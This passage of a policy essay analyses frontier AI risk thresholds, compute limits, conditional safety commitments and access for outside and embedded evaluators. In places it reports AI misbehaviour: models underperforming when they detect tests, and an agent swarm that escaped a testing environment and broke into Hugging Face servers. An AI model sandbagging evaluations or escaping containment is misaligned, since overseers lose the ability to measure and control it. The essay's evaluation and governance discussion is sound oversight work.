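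The total also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's public interface. They set it at 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Safety filters on a public model lower it to about 0.6 for unskilled attackers and 0.45 for the most sophisticated. If the company vets its customers, the factor is 0.001 for unskilled attackers but 0.09 for states, whose agents can pose as legitimate buyers. In the example, open weights would raise the added harm from $25 million to $50 million, and a factor of 0.01 would cut it to $250,000. So the same model might be acceptable under one form of release but not another, a point that none of the three companies' thresholds makes explicit.

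### Why cyber is the easier case

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of harm a year, then estimated how much the model would add.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $67.9 billion |
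| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, although the law applies it to a single incident and not to a year's worth of small ones. To stay below that figure, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9). It is not known whether any company's vetting does that.

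Anterola and colleagues repeatedly stress that these calibrations are illustrative. The $500 billion estimate has a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided it among ten types of attack by choosing values that added up to that total, and they have no source for the exposure factors. The calculation also leaves out defensive uses of AI, which would lower the figures, and any improvement in attacks that would have happened anyway, which would raise them. In the $25 million example, counting only the 500 extra attempts would give $15 million.

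The dollar figures also do little to locate a threshold. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated network attack still adds $49.9 billion a year, mostly through phishing, email fraud and similar crimes. At GPT-5.5's success rate, the figure is $55.9 billion. All of these figures are so far above $1 billion that the comparison gives no reason to begin safeguards at one level of skill rather than well below it.

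Anterola and colleagues are therefore right not to base their proposed minimum on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards if a model completes the simulated network attack even once, with the computing budget, software setup and number of trials fixed in advance. No model released before 2026 had done so. A single success is also easier to agree on than a success rate of 5 or 10 percent, because nobody has to defend a particular percentage, and this makes it something of a focal point.

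The number of trials still matters a great deal. The threshold test requires the lower end of a standard confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result. But with the interval chosen, one success in any number of trials meets this requirement. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would therefore have a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 trials and a 79 percent chance in 30. A developer that preferred not to cross it would want few trials, so a shared procedure has to specify the number.

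Outsiders can already run such a test, but nobody can make a company act on the result. California's SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a minimum standard common to all developers. That rule alone gives a company some reason to promise less in its framework.

### Why biology has no number

The method breaks down for biology because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to estimate the attempts, success rates and harm per success that the formula requires. The estimates are expert opinion and can't be corrected with data on attacks, as bad estimates in cybercrime eventually are.

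Anterola and colleagues break an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. If a novice has a 50 percent chance of getting through planning and a 1 percent chance of getting through all the later stages, the overall chance is 0.5 percent. A model that guarantees success at planning raises this only to 1 percent. Current tests mostly measure knowledge that helps with planning, and models already score near the top on some of them. Success at the practical stages matters more, and laboratory automation and biological design tools are making it easier, but no good measurements of it exist.

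Anthropic ran the trials that come closest to testing the whole process, comparing how well people wrote protocols with and without a model. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, the results had no confidence intervals, and a model that detects a test may underperform, so the differences between models might be mostly noise. No other company can repeat these trials independently.

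Anterola and colleagues give no number for biology, but they describe how a minimum could be set once experts have estimated AI's effect on each stage. Simulations would combine the estimates, and the threshold would apply if the result at the 90th percentile exceeded a preset figure, such as a doubling of the chance of success, with the gains concentrated in the practical stages. The three companies' wording agrees most closely in biology, although nobody can yet measure what they have agreed on. A good test exists for cyber, but one of the companies has no cyber threshold.

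### Automated AI research

For automated research, Anterola and colleagues don't base the threshold on expected harm, because nobody has observed the harms in question. They look instead for the minimum that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all already accepted. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months," which they take to mean three. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate, which they treat as lasting a year. On these readings, both thresholds require the same amount of extra progress. If a normal year brings 12 points of progress, a year at double the rate brings 12 extra. Three months at five times the normal rate bring 15 points instead of 3, which is also 12 extra. Google DeepMind's term, "substantially," is vague enough to fit either threshold.

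Their common minimum is therefore progress at five times the trend for at least three months. They measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the trend.

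Equal amounts of extra progress don't make the thresholds equivalent, though. A company that advanced at four times its normal rate for two years would far exceed Anthropic's threshold, if AI was responsible, but never reach the common minimum. The 2.7 for Mythos Preview would also have been enough for a doubling if the pace had lasted and automation explained it. Anterola and colleagues also note that a company could delay a release to make the time between models appear longer. Their measure is retrospective, because a new model's abilities show how fast research went before anyone could use that model for research.

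Anthropic's threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. On November 9, 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both can be true, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. But rivals don't have the company's forecast, so a threshold it can cross by changing that forecast is a poor signal to them.

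### Round numbers in the law

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by counting the computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting for models above 10^26. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

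A power of ten is an obvious choice for a compute threshold because a less round number, such as 7 × 10^25, would need a specific justification. Schelling's negotiators settled on round numbers for the same reason. However, nothing in particular happens to a model at 10^26 operations, and there are other powers of ten to choose from. The EU set its threshold at 10^25, while the US set its at 10^26.

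Counting operations is also fairly simple. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. If 20,000 chips each have a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieve 40 percent of it, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second and needs about 145 days to reach 10^26. The developer can work this out before training begins, when no one can yet test the model's capabilities. An inspector with access to the records could check the calculation without learning much about how the company trains its models.

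A compute threshold looks suitable as a convention by the second and third tests drawn from Lewis, because a different number would also have worked and developers can make their compliance public comparatively easily. Since compute is a proxy for danger, the threshold works only as long as the most dangerous models are also the ones that took the most compute to train.

### Frontier models under the line

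That assumption has weakened quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it answers. A count of training operations does not include that computing power.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on X and added that the real number was often far lower and that people tend to overestimate it, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the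 disclosure. The figures include reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes on the forum LessWrong, so the low counts don't result from omitting that later stage of training.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more compute. If so, Anthropic would presumably still count as a frontier developer under SB 53, because the law covers a company that has trained even one model above the threshold. But duties that apply to individual models would not cover some of the company's best ones. And a rival that relied only on efficient training could reach similar ability without ever coming under the law.

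The disclosure also weakens the case that compute is easy to verify, because outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's training compute had tended to be too high. An inspector with access to the records would be more accurate, but a convention depends on what rivals can see, and neither rivals nor the public can see those records.

Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. Anthropic's policy gives a threefold yearly improvement in the efficiency of training methods as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^25 next year and fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold in a little over two years. Each reduction would also cover more companies, many with models that are no longer remarkable, and would reopen the debate over where to set the threshold, which the round number had settled. backslashN worries about a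 more serious consequence for several proposed international agreements, which rely on monitoring the large clusters of chips that dangerous models are supposed to need. Such models may soon need far smaller clusters, if they don't already.

A compute threshold can serve as an easy first filter. The EU AI Act partly uses one this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, but developers can rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. The law therefore doesn't depend entirely on the number, but it again requires the judgments about capabilities that the threshold was meant to avoid.

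### What might replace compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and he published OpenAI's own record. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on loss would account for better training methods.

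*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined that record, which covers 13 models, for METR. Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If Anterola and colleagues had measured progress by loss, OpenAI would have passed their threshold of five times the trend for three months. Measured by the capabilities index, Mythos Preview reached only about half that threshold. The two results concern different companies and slightly different periods, but they suggest that agreeing on "five times" achieves very little until the companies also agree on what to measure.

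Developers would also have to agree on the text used to measure loss. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, which other companies don't have. A public sample would let everyone run the same test, but it could end up in training data, which would make a low loss less informative.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and shared Anthropic's loss record in return, but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. First, loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second,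 Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan believes models are more likely to pick up aims their developers didn't intend.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) had already proposed reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

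Capability thresholds track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but they are harder for a rival to check. METR had unusually good access when it studied how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, though even with the full evidence, they and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster, so rivals could not see much of the evidence they would need to check whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

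## Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

A developer can decide in advance how it will respond if its rivals are careless, even if it cannot see everything they do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all discuss this in their safety frameworks. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones, and Anthropic promises to strengthen its safeguards in some cases where its rivals have strong ones. Both are conditional commitments, meaning that what the developer promises depends on what other developers do.

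### OpenAI's adjustment clause

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stated that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It attached four conditions. Before adjusting anything, OpenAI would have to:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
2. acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
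3. judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm;
4. still keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. But the conditions narrow the clause considerably, because OpenAI can't retreat quietly or become the least careful company.

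The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a rival's carelessness makes it easier to meet. Suppose that one unprotected model lets criminals do 100 units of harm a year. A second would add only 5, because most criminals who want an unprotected model already have one. Once company C has released such a model, company A can drop its own safeguards and add only 5 units. If C then restores its safeguards, the criminals move to A's model and the harm falls only from 105 to 100. Each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits this problem but may not remove it.

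Google DeepMind makes a related point but attaches no promise to it. In its September 2025 framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, the company says its approach would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." Rivals could read this as an appeal to do more or as a justification for doing less. The claim is close to true for misuse, since criminals can switch models, but less so for accidents, where one company's care still helps.

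### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was much firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that approach. Anthropic explained that safety is a collective action problem because overall risk depends on several developers. If one of them paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

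The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve existing filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
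| Help with new kinds of such weapons | Apply those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | A similar argument that covers well-resourced attackers, probably with much better security |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, how Anthropic monitors them, and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
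| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, full logs of critical AI development work, and systematic tests of the models' behavior | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anthropic's own plans mostly describe work it will do, while the recommendations describe results a developer should be able to demonstrate. Anthropic expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will achieve the recommended results for known weapons and sabotage. For automated research, it says it can't guarantee on its own how safe such advanced AI will be.

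An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
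- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or soon to have them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay anything.

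None of these commitments requires a delay in the situation people worry about most, a close race where even one competitor's safety is poor or unknown. But if Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reason plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the risk report.

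### The dispute over version 3.0

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

One answer is that the old promise already included an exception. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic had allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. But Anthropic didn't use that exception. It gave up the stricter commitment even though, by its own account, no rival had yet triggered the exception. Mowshowitz's complaint about reliance therefore seems fair, even if the new policy turns out to be wiser.

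Anthropic responds that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In April, after readers asked about the new wording, it also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and said that this had been true under version 3.0 as well. That freedom has some value, but rivals can't plan around it as they could around a commitment. In the earlier assurance game, A would choose to safeguard if B credibly promised to do so whatever happened. Anthropic's old commitment could have had that effect on rivals only if they believed Anthropic would keep it under pressure, and the revision suggests they would have been right to doubt this.

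### Has anyone used these clauses?

Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the three commitments about competitors almost unchanged and adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The updates also changed the definition of a highly capable model, and therefore when two of the commitments can apply. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2.

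The question became practical in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it intends to reflect the definition of "highly capable." Zinner quotes the company as still "evaluating the implications." The commitment for a company in the lead applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, which is hard to imagine while OpenAI's progress is accelerating. The commitment to match careful competitors applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about the safety of every close rival. If it has neither kind of evidence, it can meet its threshold without being committed to a delay.

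Anthropic can still choose to slow down on its own. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the company's stock market filing that it would not slow frontier development unilaterally. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

OpenAI would have to announce any use of its adjustment clause, and there is no sign that it has done so. At least once in 2026 it added safeguards instead, for Astra. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework under way in August could alter the clause. OpenAI has also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and the European Union, while stating that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. According to the newer document, the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. The adjustment clause probably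 matters most for those practices, since a rival's carelessness doesn't usually excuse a company from a legal duty.

Google DeepMind's statement contains no trigger for the company to invoke. Anterola and colleagues were still using the September 2025 version of the company's framework in July 2026.

### Are conditional promises what a convention needs?

In one sense every convention is conditional. Drivers keep right, for example, because other drivers do. Lewis thought people in a convention already have this attitude, and a company puts it in writing when it promises to be careful if its rivals are. If a company would take the same precautions whatever its rivals did, it doesn't need a convention.

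Under Anthropic's security recommendations, a developer with very capable models should protect them against theft by the strongest plausible attackers, but it needn't treat other developers in a credible safety regime as potential thieves. As more developers join, each has fewer attackers to guard against, so complying can become easier. That gives a company a reason to comply because others do, which is the first of the tests drawn from Lewis.

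A convention such as driving on the right survives the occasional breach, whereas a single careless developer can trigger OpenAI's clause. Mengesha wants developers to adopt transparent, conditional rules, but similarly objects that Anthropic's old exit clause relaxed a commitment without improving safety.

A clause of this kind also makes the company that adopts it harder to rely on. In the earlier assurance game, A uses safeguards only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. Suppose B has a 90 percent chance of keeping its safeguards if nobody provokes it, but will drop them if C does, and C is also 90 percent reliable. A can then be only 81 percent sure of B (0.9 × 0.9). If any of four companies as reliable as C could set off B's clause, the figure falls to 59 percent, and A skips its own safeguards even though nobody has yet done anything careless.

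OpenAI has a reason to react to a single rival, since one unprotected model can be enough for criminals. A clause that applied only after most developers had relaxed their safeguards would be closer to a convention, but OpenAI would then have to maintain safeguards that might no longer prevent much misuse.

### Three companies

Suppose three companies have safeguards that an expert could score from 0 to 10. A starts at 8, B at 7 and C at 4. The table shows their final scores if all three follow the same rule and keep applying it until the scores stop changing.

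| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop to the weakest rival's level | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Drop to one point above the weakest rival | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The same, but everyone underestimates its rivals by two points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise to the level that both rivals have reached | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Under the first rule, A and B immediately lower their safeguards to C's level. If C later cuts its safeguards to 2, they can follow, but if C then improves to 6, the rule doesn't require them to raise theirs again.

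OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective resembles the second rule, and it helps. A and B still lose several points, but they stop at 5, and C has no excuse to go lower.

That protection disappears if the companies misjudge each other, even though each still tries to be more careful than its weakest rival. If every company underestimates its rivals by two points, A and B see C's 4 as a 2 and drop to 3, one point above their estimate. In the next round, each company sees its weakest rival's 3 as a 1 and drops to 2. After one more round all three are at 1, and they stop there only because no company can appear to score below zero.

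Under the last rule, safeguard levels rise. Both of C's rivals are at 7 or above, so C rises to 7. If C later goes to 8, B has to follow. Misjudgment does less damage under this rule. If C underestimates the others by two points, it rises to 5 instead of 7, but no developer lowers its level.

The upward rule has its own weakness, though. If C never adopts it and stays at 4, A and B don't have to rise, because only one of each company's two rivals has a high score. They keep whatever safeguards they would have had anyway. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors has the same weakness, since it applies only when all the relevant competitors are careful. Anthropic may never have to act on it, so the promise is easy to make and a rival learns little from it. The commitment to match a single competitor's better safeguard is much easier to trigger, but Anthropic doesn't promise to delay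 a model for it.

### Seeing what a rival has done

A developer applying one of these clauses can't check on a rival as easily as a driver can see which side of the road an oncoming car is on. It has to find out how dangerous the rival's model is and how good the rival's safeguards are, and the rival may have good reasons for keeping both secret. Anthropic admits in its policy that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its commitments apply, and will have to use its best judgment.

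OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a model, which is easier to observe than development. But developers set different thresholds for high risk, so a rival may not classify its model as high-risk, and OpenAI would have to test it from outside. Whether the rival has "comparable safeguards" is even harder to judge, because a company can protect a model through vetting and monitoring that outsiders never see. The clause also doesn't apply to a model that a rival uses only internally, where it might speed up research or sabotage it. Anthropic's commitments do cover models that competitors have developed but not released, or will soon develop, but a competitor may keep those secret.

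Even good access to a developer's data may not settle whether it has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic had estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, its threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures. METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. If OpenAI had had a clause that depended on whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold, OpenAI would have had to judge that with far less evidence.

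It might also have missed the November announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold. The stock market filing mentioned this, but Zinner found no notice of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

A developer applying its own clause has an interest in finding that a rival's safeguards are weak, because that finding could let it save money or release sooner. Its rivals will therefore have trouble trusting the finding, and they may relax their own safeguards in response. To prevent this, the companies need to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach, what evidence would establish it, and who decides. Otherwise, rivals can mistake a company's honest response to a breach for a new breach.

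Mengesha proposes a public registry that would do part of this. A government authority would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers and others would file plans in a standard format stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their triggers occurred. Mengesha designed the registry for crises, but developers could file their clauses about competitors in the same way. Each could then see which events would make the others relax or tighten their safeguards. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vagueness gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Someone would still need enough access to determine whether a trigger had occurred.

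## Access for outside evaluators

A developer that promises to match careful rivals has to find out how careful they are, but no company will open its systems to a competitor. An independent evaluator could check all of them, provided the companies give it access and let it publish its findings. Since 2023, developers have gone from letting evaluators test an unreleased model to giving a few of them workspace in the company's offices.

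### Testing before release

In the older arrangement, a developer gives outsiders a model before launch so they can test it for dangerous capabilities. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do this testing with developers' permission. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with governments as voluntary. Private testers include METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

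*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's terms for outside testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. If a test requires it, OpenAI may give them a model with fewer safeguards or let them read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This reasoning can reveal that the model is deliberately doing badly. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. The terms include no minimum testing time. OpenAI reviews and approves what testers publish, and its contracts treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. A tester who finds a serious problem before launch therefore can't publish it without OpenAI's written approval.

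Sometimes outsiders review a company's method instead of running their own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with open weights, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticize its design. After their review, OpenAI changed parts of the experiment and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

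METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies supply access and computing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports going back to March 2023. Twelve involved a partnership with the developer, which was always OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. On this evidence, giving METR early access is more a practice of two companies than an industry norm. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

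Access became deeper and somewhat broader in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but METR kept editorial control. In May, METR (2026) also used its independence to publish a review whose original version found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

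### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model comes too late to catch some dangers. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that a test of the final model could not have caught this incident, which happened much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't learn about by questioning the model. A model may also behave better than usual if it recognizes that it is being tested.

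Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a remedy that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). As the first step of a larger plan to slow AI development, he called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models, and the processes that train them, are producing the behavior the company intends. Anthropic committed to this whether or not anyone else did, and Amodei wanted governments to require its rivals to do the same.

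Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's staff. Embedded evaluators resemble these supervisors more in their daily work than in their authority. A bank supervisor works for a government and can demand records and order changes, while an embedded evaluator is there because the company invited it. Supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR publishes its conclusions. Publishing is more useful for a convention because rival developers can read the conclusions.

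On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and talking to Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR staff have company equipment and workspace.

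*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic used that right heavily in METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

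Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, and says they shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. The Accenture deal is in slight tension with that aim, because Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a partner in a program this size has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

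### Whether the others have followed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access." OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and work internally. The table compares the two most fully described pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

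| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Ongoing, by Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| **Access** | "Employee-like," including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, records of past runs |
| **Limits on publishing** | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

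METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

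These pilots are worth having, but they aren't what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and what it received. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a broader agreement in which companies pledged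 to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have done less in public. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot in February and March, and xAI has given METR access to models. Both steps fall well short of embedding evaluators, and there is no clear sign that any of the three has gone further.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

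Between Altman's pledge and the first pilots, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said on October 9 that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had done.

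The fired researchers' account is quite different. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him any more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote in a letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

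Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the messages at issue. If Korbak's account is accurate, an employee whose job included talking to an evaluator lost that job over how he did it, without learning what was allowed. His former colleagues would have good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its policies were clear to its own staff, but an evaluator still couldn't have known what an employee was free to say.

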